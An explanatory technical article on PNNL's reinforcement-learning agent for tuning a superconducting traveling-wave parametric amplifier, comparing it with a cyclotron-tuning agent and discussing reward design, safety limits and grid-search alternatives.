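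Gonski and colleagues report that the agent tuned a KI-TWPA autonomously and in real time by adjusting bias current, pump frequency and pump power. It received a reward proportional to the measured gain. The May 2025 plan also listed low noise and stability as things to reward, but the white paper leaves such additions to future work. Gonski and colleagues do not describe an agent that chooses its own measurements.

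The advance over the talk is still real. A live amplifier is noisy, it drifts, and its behavior depends on its history. It can also stop superconducting if the agent drives it too hard. An agent that works only on a table of recorded gains would be of little use to an experimenter.

### The test with one control fixed

The white paper describes one test of the agent, in which the researchers sometimes held one of the three controls at a fixed value. "Preliminary results" suggest that the agent recovered quickly.

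This is a sensible test because the best value of each control depends on the other two, so an agent that had merely memorized one good combination of settings would fail. For example, suppose someone lowers the bias of Howe and colleagues' simulated amplifier by 20%, from 220 µA to 176 µA, and locks it there. By the gain formula, the pump current then has to rise by 25% to restore the gain, which means 1.9 dB more pump power. The lower bias also reduces the line's inductance, which raises a band gap near 12 GHz by about 26 MHz, and the pump frequency has to follow.

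The extra power may also be risky, since a change of 2 dB or less sometimes stopped the film from superconducting in PNNL's magnet tests.

Gonski and colleagues do not say whether "recover" means that the agent restored the original gain or only found the best gain still available. With the bias locked slightly low, the agent may be able to restore the original gain. With the pump frequency locked far from its best value, the phase matching may be so poor that no choice of bias and pump power can restore it. The researchers also don't say whether the agent had practised with fixed controls during training. The result is more impressive if it hadn't, because the agent then had to cope with a new restriction rather than one it had learned to handle.

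The test also doesn't show how the agent would handle a change in the amplifier's surroundings. Fixing a control limits the settings the agent can reach, but each remaining setting gives the same gain as before. A new cooldown, or a change in temperature or magnetic field, can alter the gain at every setting, so what the agent has learned about good combinations may no longer hold. One way to test this would be to let the agent find an operating point, ramp the magnet, and measure how long the agent takes to find another.

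### Missing numbers

Gonski and colleagues do not name the learning algorithm. They also do not say how long training took, how many trials the agent needed, or whether it used what it had learned from recorded data when it moved to the live amplifier or started again from scratch. They do not report how long the agent takes to tune the amplifier, the gain it reaches, the noise at that setting, or how often it fails. Boutan's slides don't include these details either, although one slide shows the agent's rewards over time during training.

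Some of the omissions make the result hard to evaluate. The white paper doesn't include the number of trials, so readers can't tell whether the claim of swift recovery rests on a handful of runs or hundreds. It gives no tuning time, so the agent's speed can't be compared with that of an ordinary procedure such as HAYSTAC's 6-second routine for its JPA. The noise matters because an amplifier can have high gain at a setting where its noise is no longer low. The white paper also contains no comparison with another method or with a skilled operator working on the same amplifier.

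The passage's brevity is not in itself a bad sign, because a survey this broad has little space for any one project. But the same white paper gives figures for other projects. For instance, a neutrino trigger at CERN ran live at a stable rate of about 5 Hz, and its developers put its efficiency at 30% or higher. The lack of similar figures for the amplifier agent, together with the word "preliminary", suggests that the work was at an early stage when the passage was written.

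### From one amplifier to a working instrument

ADMX would be the obvious user, since Gonski and colleagues attribute most of its dead time to resetting the amplifier. But ADMX uses a JPA, and an agent trained on a KI-TWPA would have to learn the new device almost from scratch. The agent would also have to fit into ADMX's operating loop, in which the experiment moves the tuning rod, measures the cavity's transmission and reflection, adjusts the antenna, resets the amplifier, measures the noise and records data. It would have to succeed repeatedly for months, and a poor setting that goes unnoticed would reduce the experiment's sensitivity at that frequency.

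At least one axion search has used a traveling-wave amplifier, a Josephson TWPA, as described in a 2023 article that PNNL lists among Boutan's publications. The present agent would suit a haloscope with a KI-TWPA better than it suits ADMX's current receiver.

Users of a quantum computer judge an amplifier by how often they identify the qubits' states correctly, which a high average gain does not guarantee. PNNL's facility has operated qubits, so it could in principle test the agent this way, but neither Boutan nor Gonski and colleagues report that the agent has tuned an amplifier during qubit readout.

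PNNL's own axion work may offer a nearer opportunity. Boutan has used his Early Career award to design a two-cavity search as part of ADMX, and PNNL (2025) expected it to be the first axion search at the laboratory. The mock search that Boutan and colleagues have begun will also expose KI-TWPAs to repeated magnetic-field ramps of several tesla. An automatic tuner would have to work under those conditions, although the researchers do not mention the agent in their plans for the study.

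## How does an agent learn to tune an amplifier?

An agent learns to tune by repeatedly measuring the amplifier, changing its settings and receiving a reward, until it favours the changes that lead to high rewards. Gonski and colleagues say little about how PNNL's agent learns, but a similar project in Switzerland is well documented. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes training an agent to tune a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates protons along a spiral path.

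### Tuning as a series of decisions

The table shows how the standard terms of reinforcement learning apply to both machines. PNNL has not published the observation, the episode or the form of the policy it uses for the amplifier, so the table gives plausible choices for those three.

| Term | Meaning | Amplifier | Cyclotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent reads at each step | Gain across the band, present settings, refrigerator temperature | 14 readings, including beam phases, beam losses and temperatures |
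| Action | What the agent changes | Bias current, pump frequency, pump power | 13 coil currents and one voltage |
| Reward | The score after each action | A number proportional to the measured gain | Highest when the phases match a reference, losses are low and the correction coils carry little current |
| Episode | One attempt at tuning | From a starting point to a target gain or a step limit | At most 40 steps |
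| Policy | The rule that turns an observation into an action | A neural network | A neural network with two layers of 256 units |

The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1.

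The return matters because a good change often lowers the gain at first. Suppose the amplifier has 14 dB of gain and the reward is the gain in decibels. If the agent leaves the settings alone, its next four rewards are 14, 14, 14 and 14. If it raises the bias current, the gain falls to 8 dB because the pump frequency no longer suits the bias current. Correcting the frequency brings the gain to 16 dB, and adjusting the pump power brings it to 20 dB, where it stays. With a discount of 0.9, the four-step return is 48.1 for doing nothing and 53.2 for making the change. With a discount of 0.5, the returns are 26.3 and 23.5, so an agent that counted only these four rewards would leave the settings alone.

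Haj Tahar and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, so a reward 40 steps away keeps 67% of its weight. At a discount of 0.9, it would keep 1.5%.

The observation should contain whatever affects the result of the next action. This is difficult for a KI-TWPA because, for example, trapped vortices change how the amplifier responds, but no instrument in the setup counts them. Designers often add recent settings and measurements to the observation so that the policy can infer some of what isn't measured directly. The cyclotron agent's observation also included the temperatures of the magnets and the bunker because both affect the machine slowly.

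### From one measurement to the next

With invented numbers, one cycle of training on an amplifier could go like this:

1. The network analyser sweeps a weak tone across the band. The program compares the result with a sweep taken with the pump off and finds an average gain of 9 dB.
2. The program combines the gain with the present settings: 300 µA of bias, and a pump at 14.20 GHz and 22 dBm. It scales each number to lie between −1 and 1 so that the units don't affect how much weight it gets.
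3. The policy takes these numbers and returns an action, which is to raise the pump frequency by 10 MHz and leave the other controls alone.
4. A separate piece of software checks that the new settings are within safe limits and sends them to the instruments.
5. The program waits for the amplifier and the refrigerator to settle.
6. The analyser measures again. The average gain is now 12 dB, so the agent receives a reward of 12.
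7. The program stores the old observation, the action, the reward and the new observation. The learning algorithm uses such records to improve the policy, and the next cycle begins from the new observation.

After training, the first six steps continue, but the policy no longer has to change. Haj Tahar and colleagues considered their agent trained once it completed every episode within 10 steps.

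### A worked example: Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard textbook method and serves here only as an example, since PNNL's agent may use a different one. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The value estimates the return that follows if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each cycle, the program updates the value:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

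The situation after the action is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

In the cycle above, the action was to raise the pump frequency by 10 MHz, and the reward was 12. Suppose the old value of that action was 4, the best next value is 10, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1.

- The new evidence suggests a value of 12 + 0.9 × 10 = 21.
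- This is 21 − 4 = 17 more than the old value.
- The program adds a tenth of the difference, so the new value is 4 + 0.1 × 17 = 5.7.

If the same thing happens again, the value rises to 7.23. Each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so closing 90% of the initial gap takes 22 repetitions. A higher learning rate would be faster, but a single misleading measurement would distort the estimate more. Janssen and colleagues saw their amplifier occasionally switch states between two measurements. At a learning rate of 0.1, an outlier caused by such a switch moves the estimate by only a tenth of the error.

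The agent also has to explore. If it always chose the action with the highest estimated value, it might never try a better one whose estimate is still low. A common solution is to choose the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise, but a random action may be dangerous on a live amplifier.

### Policy methods for continuous controls

An amplifier's controls are continuous, so a table of values works poorly. For example, 200 bias currents, 1,000 pump frequencies and 20 pump powers make four million operating points, and the table needs a value for every action at each one. A neural network can estimate the values instead, but the program still has to find the best of infinitely many possible actions at every step.

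Policy methods avoid this search by training a network, called the actor, to produce the action directly. A second network, the critic, estimates how good the result will be.

*Enhanced Qubit Readout via Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterjee, Schwinger and Gao, 2025) used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to design microwave pulses. The actor outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number it controls, and the program draws the action at random from that distribution. For an amplifier, the actor might output a mean change in pump frequency of 6 MHz with a standard deviation of 3 MHz, and the program might draw 9 MHz. The update makes changes near 9 MHz more likely if the result is better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is worse. PPO also limits how much a single update can alter the networks, so a few lucky trials can't change the policy drastically.

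Haj Tahar and colleagues used the twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) algorithm. Its actor produces a single action for each observation, and the program adds random noise during training to explore nearby settings. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter a tendency to overrate actions. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics' estimates time to improve.

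PPO and TD3 need very different amounts of data. PPO learns from trials made with the current policy and then discards them. This was practical for Chatterjee and colleagues because they could simulate 640,000 pulses in about three minutes. At one second per trial, the same number of live measurements would take more than a week. TD3 stores its past trials and learns from them repeatedly, and the cyclotron agent needed between 114 and 1,117 live steps, depending on the configuration. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison of the methods, but an agent that has to learn on a real amplifier has good reason to reuse its data.

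### Recorded data or a live amplifier?

Boutan's team began with recorded data, which is safe and fast to train on but contains nothing about settings that nobody tried. These gaps can cause errors in Q-learning, because each update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, and the action with that value may be missing from the recording. A live trial would reveal an estimate that is too high, but the recording has no result to correct it. The inflated estimate then raises the values of the actions that lead to that state. Designers can counter this by keeping the agent close to recorded settings or by lowering the values of unfamiliar ones, but either remedy makes it harder to discover a better setting outside the recorded range.

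A model can fill in the gaps between recorded settings. Haj Tahar and colleagues built one from data covering more than 63 days of cyclotron operation. It explained 99% of the variation in the beam's phases on data they had held back. They then trained agents on the model before letting them tune the real machine.

Pretraining had mixed results. The researchers varied the number of turns the protons make before they leave the cyclotron, which changes how the beam responds to the controls. At 73 turns, the pretrained agent learned faster and more smoothly than one that started from scratch. At 89 turns, with two of the four accelerating resonators switched off, the pretrained agent was unstable, while the agent that started from scratch needed only 114 steps. (The article's summary table lists the 114-step run as pretrained, but the text clearly describes it as starting from scratch.) Haj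 Tahar and colleagues conclude that pretraining works only if the model matches the conditions on the real machine.

An agent trained on recordings from a previous cooldown may have to unlearn what it knows if the amplifier has changed since then. Comparing it with a second agent that starts from scratch would show whether the recordings helped. The recordings also need to include everything the reward depends on, because an agent can't learn to avoid noise or heat from recordings of gain alone.

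Live training avoids the mismatch but takes longer. The cyclotron's main magnet originally needed about 60 seconds to settle after each change. The researchers cut this to 10 seconds by briefly driving the current past its target. Even so, the agent that learned from scratch at 72 turns took about four hours to complete 535 steps. The steps account for only an hour and a half of that. Resets at the start of each episode, which typically took 40 seconds, probably account for much of the rest.

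An amplifier responds to new settings much faster than a large magnet does, but the refrigerator takes time to recover from heating. In the setup of Janssen and colleagues, the pump left its source at about 15 dBm (32 mW) and reached the amplifier at about −25 dBm (3 µW), so nearly all the power turned into heat along the way. Even the small remainder was too much for the coldest stage to absorb, so the researchers sent it to a warmer stage after the amplifier. An agent that tries several strong pump settings in a row can heat the amplifier and spoil later measurements. It may then undervalue a good setting only because it tried it while the refrigerator was warm.

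The agent may also drive the line out of its superconducting state. This is easy to detect because the line's transmission drops sharply. Howe and colleagues use that drop to measure the critical current, raising the bias until the film stops superconducting. This is part of their standard characterization, so a brief loss of superconductivity apparently does no lasting harm when the bias rises in a controlled way. It is less clear whether repeated losses under a strong pump are also harmless. Each loss also interrupts training while the operator or the program lowers the current and waits for the line to recover.

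### Limits on the agent's actions

The simplest protection is for the software to keep each control within a fixed range, whatever the policy outputs. Haj Tahar and colleagues found safe ranges for the cyclotron's two most influential controls by scanning them manually before training. On an amplifier, some limits come from other parts of the apparatus. Janssen and colleagues could use pump frequencies only between about 9 and 11 GHz because the filters that combine and separate the pump and signal worked only in that range.

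Experimenters often run amplifiers well below their physical limits. The resonant kinetic inductance amplifier in *Three-Wave Mixing Quantum-Limited Kinetic Inductance Parametric Amplifier operating at 6 Tesla* (2023) could carry up to 180 µA of bias, but the researchers ran it at 80 µA to reduce unwanted nonlinear effects. A lower bias would have required more pump power. They also kept the pump weak while they looked for its best frequency, to keep the device from oscillating.

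For a KI-TWPA, the software should limit the combined current as well as setting separate ranges for bias and pump power, because the film carries both currents at once. For example, if the film stops superconducting at 400 µA, a bias of 320 µA and a pump amplitude of 120 µA are each safe alone, but together they peak at 440 µA. The limit also has to change with the magnetic field, which can lower the critical current. Measuring the critical current again after each change of field would keep the limit up to date.

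Limiting the size of each step also helps. If the current rises gradually, the program can react to a drop in transmission before the agent raises the current further.

Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent causes a problem. The cyclotron agent received a large negative reward whenever it triggered an interlock, an automatic safety response to beam loss or invalid readings. Penalties can make dangerous actions rarer, but only a hard limit can rule them out, because an agent learns from a penalty only after it has made the mistake. At 72 turns, the cyclotron agent triggered 21 interlocks during training, three of them after it had converged.

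When an interlock occurred, the cyclotron's software returned to the last valid settings, with a small random change so that the agent would not repeat its mistake. If that failed, the software took control away from the agent until the beam had been stable for 40 seconds. A similar procedure could be used for an amplifier, although the old settings might not restore the old gain. The program may have to switch off the pump, lower the bias, wait for the line to cool, and then gradually restore the pump and bias.

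A KI-TWPA's highest gain tends to occur close to breakdown, so strict limits may exclude the best operating point, along with the unexpected ways of running the amplifier that Boutan hopes an agent will find. A sensible compromise is to start with narrow limits and widen them as measurements show where the line remains superconducting.

### What a fixed control can reveal

PNNL tested the agent with one control held fixed, which helps show whether the policy responds to its measurements. If the researchers lock the bias at a new value, an agent that has memorized a single operating point will keep its old pump settings, and the gain will stay poor.

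Recovery rules out a single memorized point, but the agent may have memorized a list of the best pump settings for each bias current if it practised with many locked bias values during training. It could then read the locked bias and go straight to the matching settings without using the measured gain. On an unchanged amplifier, this works as well as responding to the gain and may be faster. It fails when the amplifier changes, because the list is then out of date.

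A simple way to detect a memorized list is to give the policy false gain readings while the settings stay the same. If its actions don't change, it is ignoring the gain. This test can run entirely in software, so it carries no risk to the amplifier, but it can't show whether the agent would respond well to a real change.

Starting the agent from many different settings would also help show how reliably it tunes an amplifier. *Action-Factored Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Quantum Device Tuning* (2026), for example, reports results from 100 tuning runs on superconducting qubits with random starting values. But an agent that has memorized one operating point could reach it from any start, so a convincing test also has to move the best operating point.

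Changing the magnetic field can shift the amplified band within a single cooldown, and researchers can increase the change gradually. In *Magnetic-field dependence of a Josephson traveling-wave parametric amplifier* (2024), a field parallel to the chip shifted the band by about 2 GHz, but the best gain stayed roughly the same as long as the researchers retuned the pump frequency and power. An agent that responds to its measurements should be able to follow such a shift, while one that had memorized an operating point or a list of them would fail.

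A new cooldown tests whether the agent can handle changes in the amplifier that nobody made deliberately. The test would need several cooldowns, because the amplifier might barely change in any one of them.

A new device is the hardest test. Howe and colleagues expect their films to vary so much that they make nine versions of each design, in the hope that some will have the right impedance. If a new chip's inductance is 10% higher, a band gap near 12 GHz moves down by more than 500 MHz. Designs differ even more than chips of the same design. Malnou and colleagues ran their amplifier with a bias of 1.5 mA, over four times the highest bias in PNNL's magnet tests, so a policy that has learned currents in microamperes would be useless there. A policy might transfer better if the program expressed the bias as a fraction of each device's critical current and the pump frequency as a distance from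 its band gap.

In all three tests, the researchers should first measure the gain at the old settings. If it is still high, the agent has nothing to recover from. They should also scan the controls thoroughly to find how much gain is available, so that they don't mistake a limit of the device for a failure by the agent.

They also need to decide whether the agent may continue learning during the test. If the agent still finds a good operating point with its policy frozen, it has learned a way of tuning that works under new conditions. If it has to learn more, the number of extra trials matters. The agent in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025) keeps learning because it has to correct a quantum processor's drift while the processor runs.

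Earlier training may not help an agent learn faster when conditions change. Haj Tahar and colleagues took the policy that had learned to tune the cyclotron at 73 turns and continued training it at 74. It needed 1,117 steps and triggered 51 interlocks, while the agent that started from scratch at 72 turns had needed only 535 steps. If an amplifier agent needs as many trials after a cooldown as a new agent would, its earlier training will have saved the experimenters no time.

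## What should the agent be rewarded for?

The agent should be rewarded for how much the amplifier improves the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole receiver. Gonski and colleagues instead used a reward proportional to the measured gain. This is a convenient first choice because a network analyser measures gain in one quick sweep, while a careful noise measurement can take hours. Gain also drops sharply when the film stops superconducting, so the reward discourages this without a separate rule. But high gain can come with extra noise, narrow bandwidth, early saturation or instability.

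### Gain against noise

Suppose the agent can choose between two operating points, and the second amplifier in the chain has a noise temperature of 3 K.

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 25 dB (a factor of 316) | 18 dB (a factor of 63) |
| Noise of the parametric amplifier | 1.0 K | 0.25 K |
| Contribution of the second amplifier | 3 K/316 = 0.01 K | 3 K/63 = 0.05 K |
| System noise | 1.01 K | 0.30 K |

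An agent rewarded for gain picks point A. The extra 7 dB of gain there reduces the second amplifier's noise contribution by only 0.04 K, while the parametric amplifier adds 0.75 K more noise. A haloscope's scan rate is inversely proportional to the square of the system noise, so the haloscope scans about 11 times slower at point A. If the cavity adds 0.1 K of thermal noise at both points, it still scans about 8 times slower.

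Real amplifiers can have high gain and still add noise well above the quantum limit. In *Axion Haloscope Using an 18 T High Temperature Superconducting Magnet*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2022) used a Josephson parametric converter, a relative of the JPA with a ring of four junctions. They typically ran it at 27 dB of gain and measured 0.50 K of added noise, about four times the quantum limit. The next amplifier in the chain contributed less than 0.005 K, so more gain could hardly have reduced the total noise. They suggest several possible causes, including signal loss, mismatched impedances, and a link between gain and noise that arises when circulators isolate the amplifier imperfectly.

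In a JPA, two operating points with the same gain can differ in noise. *Systematic Approach for Tuning Flux-driven Josephson Parametric Amplifiers for Stochastic Small Signals* (Kutlu, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) reports maps of gain and noise over a range of pump frequencies and powers. The maps support CAPP's rule that the lowest pump power for a given gain also gives the lowest noise. Because noise takes much longer to measure than gain, the researchers mapped it at only a few bias currents and assumed the pattern held at the others. A reward for gain alone would not favor the lowest-power point among those with the same gain.

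The same rule could mislead an agent that tunes a KI-TWPA. Bias current can replace pump power, so an agent that minimized pump power would raise the bias current towards the critical current, and the amplifier would saturate earlier.

### How much gain is enough?

More gain helps only until the noise of the next amplifier no longer matters. *Near-Quantum-Limited Readout for the Princeton Axion Search* (Wiedemann, Kolevatov et al., 2026) explains why the required gain depends on frequency. The best cold semiconductor amplifiers have a noise temperature of about 1.5 K both at 2 to 5 GHz and at 200 to 500 MHz. That is about 10 quanta in the higher range but 100 in the lower one, where each photon has less energy. To reduce the next amplifier's contribution to about 0.3 quanta, a parametric amplifier needs about 15 dB of gain in the higher range and 25 dB in the lower.

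The Princeton amplifier is a KI-TWPA for signals below 1 GHz. To ease the gain requirement, Wiedemann and colleagues read out its idler, which lies above 2 GHz. They tested the amplifier at several pump powers, with peak gains from 12 to 30 dB. The noise fell as the gain rose until its minimum levelled off at 2.5 quanta, but higher gain continued to widen the low-noise band. Howe and colleagues saw a similar plateau, at 1.1 quanta of excess noise, once the gain exceeded about 20 dB.

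These two results are fairly reassuring about rewarding the agent for gain, because that reward would lead it to settings with low noise. But the agent would keep raising the gain even when further increases brought little benefit, and the side effects would grow.

Saturation is one problem with high gain. The JPAs in *Josephson Parametric Amplifier based Quantum Noise Limited Amplifier Development for Axion Search* can reach 40 dB of gain, but their operators aim for 15 to 20 dB. Above 23 dB, thermal noise alone saturated one device when the source at its input was warmer than 120 mK.

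High gain also makes the amplifier more sensitive to its pump. At 30 dB, a pump increase of 0.1 dB can raise the Princeton amplifier's gain by 0.8 dB. With fixed settings, its gain changed by no more than about 0.05 dB over at least four hours, so high gain can be stable if the pump is. After a new cooldown three months later, gains at the same settings differed by 0.6 to 0.8 dB on average. At one pump frequency, the gain also showed hysteresis, meaning it depended on how the pump power had reached its present value. The researchers did not measure noise there, but rewarding an agent for gain would not discourage it from using that frequency.

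Whether the reward favors wide bandwidth depends on how the program averages the gain. Suppose one setting gives 30 dB in a tenth of the band and 0 dB elsewhere, while another gives 18 dB throughout. The narrow spike scores higher if the program averages the gain as a power ratio (101 to 63), but the flat curve scores higher if it averages in decibels (18 to 3). Gonski and colleagues do not specify which average they used.

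Howe and colleagues tune for the gain-bandwidth product instead. They find the range of frequencies in which the gain stays within 3 dB of its peak, then multiply the width of that range by the average gain within it. In their simulation, the pump frequency with the highest product was not the one with the highest gain.

Recorded data can hide the failures caused by too much pump power. When one of three pump powers stopped the film from superconducting but the other two gave gain, Boutan and colleagues left that power out of their gain maps. That is reasonable for a map of what the amplifier can achieve, but an agent's training data should include these failures.

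### Measuring noise with a hot and a cold source

To measure noise, experimenters connect a source of known noise temperature to the receiver, record the output power, and repeat the measurement with the source at a higher temperature. The ratio of the two powers is called the Y-factor:

Y = P_hot/P_cold = (T_hot + T_add)/(T_cold + T_add).

Here T_hot and T_cold are the noise temperatures of the source, and T_add is the noise that the receiver adds. Solving for T_add gives

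T_add = (T_hot − Y·T_cold)/(Y − 1).

For example, suppose the source has a noise temperature of 0.15 K when cold and 1.05 K when hot, and the output power is three times as high when it is hot. The receiver then adds (1.05 − 3 × 0.15)/(3 − 1) = 0.30 K, the system noise of point B. At point A, the ratio would be only 1.78, because the receiver adds more noise to both the hot and cold outputs.

The method assumes that the gain stays the same. If the hot source saturates the amplifier and cuts its gain by 10%, the ratio in this example falls from 3 to 2.7, and the calculated noise rises to 0.38 K. Measurements at more than two temperatures can reveal this error, because the output power no longer rises in a straight line with the source's noise.

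Changing the temperature takes most of the time. The source needs a weak thermal link to the refrigerator so that it can warm up without heating the amplifier, but the weak link makes the source slow to settle. Wiedemann and colleagues heat their source in steps and then cool it in steps, which lets them check for drift. They wait 20 minutes at each of 12 temperature settings, so one pump setting takes four hours.

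*Improved Receiver Noise Calibration for ADMX Axion Search* (Guzzetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that ADMX's version often takes a couple of hours and covers only one frequency at a time when the JPA is on. ADMX can tolerate this because its latest run lasted almost a year, but the measurement is too slow for an agent that needs a reward after every step. At four hours per step, even the shortest training run in the cyclotron project, 114 steps, would take 19 days.

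A shot-noise tunnel junction is much faster, because its noise depends on the voltage across it, which electronics can change almost instantly. Howe and colleagues swept theirs 20 times a second. Guzzetti and colleagues note that such junctions are hard to obtain and make, which is one reason ADMX has not adopted them. PNNL may have easier access to one, since NIST made PNNL's amplifiers and supplied the junction that Howe and colleagues used.

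### Signal-to-noise improvement as a faster substitute

A receiver can also be compared with itself. The experimenter measures its gain and output noise with the parametric amplifier on and off, and calculates the signal-to-noise-ratio improvement (SNRI):

SNRI = (G_on/G_off) × (P_off/P_on).

G is the gain of the whole receiver and P is its output noise power. In decibels, the SNRI is the increase in gain minus the increase in output noise. If the second amplifier is the only source of noise when the parametric amplifier is off, the two points in the earlier example compare as follows:

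| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in gain | 25 dB | 18 dB |
| Increase in output noise | 20.3 dB | 8.0 dB |
| SNRI | 4.7 dB | 10.0 dB |

An agent rewarded for SNRI therefore picks point B. The SNRI already reflects how gain and noise affect the receiver, so nobody has to decide how many decibels of gain offset a kelvin of noise.

Guzzetti and colleagues can take the necessary readings within a minute in every data-taking cycle. They get a noise temperature by dividing the system noise, measured with the JPA off, by the SNRI. That off-state noise still requires a hot-and-cold measurement, but it is more stable and needs measuring less often. Yoon and colleagues made seven such measurements in a run of about three and a half weeks. Their system noise was typically 4.68 K with the parametric amplifier off and averaged about 0.75 K with it on, away from the cavity's resonance.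 The SNRI was therefore about 6, or 8 dB.

An agent can rank operating points without this conversion. As long as the noise with the pump off stays the same, the point with the highest SNRI also has the lowest system noise. However, a magnetic field can make a KI-TWPA's line absorb more of the signal even with the pump off. If the noise with the pump off doubled while the noise with the pump on stayed the same, the SNRI would rise by 3 dB without any improvement in the receiver. Comparing operating points at different magnetic fields therefore requires a new calibration.

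The gain and noise readings also have to be taken with the amplifier in the same state. Suppose that at point B the amplifier switches states between the two measurements, as the one in Janssen and colleagues' tests occasionally did. The program measures 18 dB of gain, then the amplifier stops amplifying and the output noise falls to its level with the pump off. The calculated SNRI is 18 dB, but the true value is 10 dB. An agent could learn to seek out unstable settings because they sometimes earn such false rewards. To catch most of these cases, the program could measure the gain again after the noise and discard the result if the gain has changed.

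The agent should also tune the amplifier with the real signal source connected. When Kutlu and colleagues switched their JPA from a noise source to the cavity, its gain usually changed by 1 to 2 dB because the two have slightly different impedances.

### Time, heat and stability

Gonski and colleagues list four aims for later rewards: signal-to-noise ratio, fast tuning, minimal heating and a stable bias point. The SNRI covers the first, but the other three can conflict with it. Similarly, in the work of Chatterjee and colleagues, accurate qubit readout conflicts with short pulses and quick resets.

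To encourage fast tuning, the program can subtract a small amount from the reward for every second that passes. A penalty per second works better than a penalty per step if the agent chooses its own measurements, as Boutan originally planned. The agent then has a reason to use quick gain sweeps at first and save noise measurements for promising settings. If the penalty is too large, the agent will settle for a mediocre operating point.

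**Minimal heating.** A separate reward term for heat gives the agent an earlier warning than the SNRI, which includes the noise from heating only after the refrigerator has warmed up, possibly several steps after the action that caused it. The term also protects other devices on the same stage. A little heat may do no harm. When Wiedemann and colleagues warmed the coldest stage from 10 to 50 mK, they found no measurable increase in noise, but at 100 mK the noise was 0.6 quanta higher. The term would hardly matter for the Princeton amplifier, whose pump warmed the stage by at most 1 mK.

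**Stability.** Drift can take hours to appear, so measuring it directly would slow tuning. A quicker test is to change the pump power by 0.1 dB and measure how much the gain changes. This identifies settings that are sensitive to pump power, but it can't predict every kind of drift.

### Weighted sums and hard limits

A weighted sum multiplies each aim by a chosen weight and adds the results. A hard limit rules out any setting that breaks a requirement, and the agent looks for the best remaining setting. The table uses invented numbers to compare three operating points under a weighted sum with a penalty of 0.10 or 0.15 dB per millikelvin, and under a hard limit of 50 mK.

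| Point | SNRI | Temperature of coldest stage | Reward, 0.10 dB/mK | Reward, 0.15 dB/mK | Reward, 50 mK limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 dB | 20 mK | **4.0** | **3.0** | 6 |
| D | 8 dB | 45 mK | 3.5 | 1.25 | **8** |
| E | 11 dB | 60 mK | **5.0** | 2.0 | Ruled out |

The agent chooses E with the lower penalty and C with the higher one. No size of penalty would make it choose D, because going from C to D gains 2 dB for 25 mK of heating, while going from D to E gains 3 dB for only 15 mK. Any penalty low enough to make D better than C therefore makes E better still. With the hard limit, the agent chooses D, because the limit rules out E regardless of its SNRI.

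A weighted sum suits aims that the experimenter is willing to trade off, such as a few more seconds of tuning for slightly less noise. A hard limit suits requirements such as keeping the film superconducting, but a badly set limit can make the results much worse. Kutlu and colleagues look for the lowest noise at a required gain, usually 20 dB. In the first example, the agent would choose point B if the minimum gain were 15 dB. A minimum of 20 dB would rule out B and leave the agent with A, where the haloscope scans 11 times more slowly.

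Hard limits also make learning more difficult if the agent starts outside them. If every setting below 15 dB gets the same failing reward, the reward doesn't distinguish 14 dB, which is close to the limit, from 3 dB. The program can solve this with a penalty that shrinks as the agent approaches the limit.

For PNNL's amplifier, a sensible reward would be the SNRI averaged in decibels over the useful band, minus a small penalty for time. Software would limit the current and temperature. The slow hot-and-cold measurement could then be a final check on the agent's choices. Measuring ten operating points at four hours each would take less than two days and would show whether the agent had found low noise or had learned to exploit errors in the faster measurement.

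## Would a simpler search do as well?

A simpler search already works well for a JPA. The axion experiments at CAPP retune their JPAs in under 2 seconds with a table of stored settings. It is not yet clear whether a simpler search would do as well as PNNL's agent for a KI-TWPA, whose gain varies so irregularly with its controls that a thorough scan takes days and a quick local search can get stuck. PNNL has not published a comparison of its agent with either method.

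### Manual tuning and the full grid

Wood, Klimovich and Tan (2024), in *Automated characterisation and operational insights of superconducting travelling wave parametric amplifiers*, describe how an experimenter typically tunes a KI-TWPA by hand:

1. With the pump off, raise the bias current until the film stops superconducting. This gives the critical current.
2. Let the film recover and set the bias to, say, half the critical current.
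3. Choose a pump frequency and raise the pump power until the film stops superconducting again. Then start over about 3 dB below that power.
4. Raise the pump frequency slowly until the gain looks promising, and adjust the pump power for the highest gain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at other pump frequencies, then repeat the whole procedure at other bias currents.

A computer can instead measure every combination on a grid. With 50 values for each of the three controls, the grid has 125,000 operating points, and measuring them at one second each takes about 35 hours. An experimenter who needed 30 seconds per point would take six weeks, working without a break.

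Wood and colleagues automated such a grid for a KI-TWPA at Oxford. Their software takes about 1.5 seconds per point, most of it for the network analyser's sweep. It always scans the bias and pump power from low to high. If the current source reaches its voltage limit or the average gain falls below −1 dB, the software treats the line as no longer superconducting. It then removes all power, waits for the refrigerator to cool, and skips the higher pump powers at that bias and frequency. The amplifier stayed below 20 mK throughout, but under manual control it regularly warmed to about 100 mK because people react more slowly. A fixed rule can therefore handle breakdown well without learning.

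The first scan covered 209,000 combinations, in steps of 50 MHz, 1 dB and 5 µA. Neighbouring points differed so much that these steps were too coarse. Finer scans showed the gain rising and falling about every 8 MHz in pump frequency, probably because the pump reflects inside the line and forms standing waves, which shift with the pump frequency and the bias current. The 35-hour grid's fifty pump frequencies, spread over 1 GHz, are 20 MHz apart, so it would skip entire peaks. But a full grid over the first scan's ranges in steps of 1 MHz, 0.2 dB and 1 µA would have about 250 million points and take 12 years.

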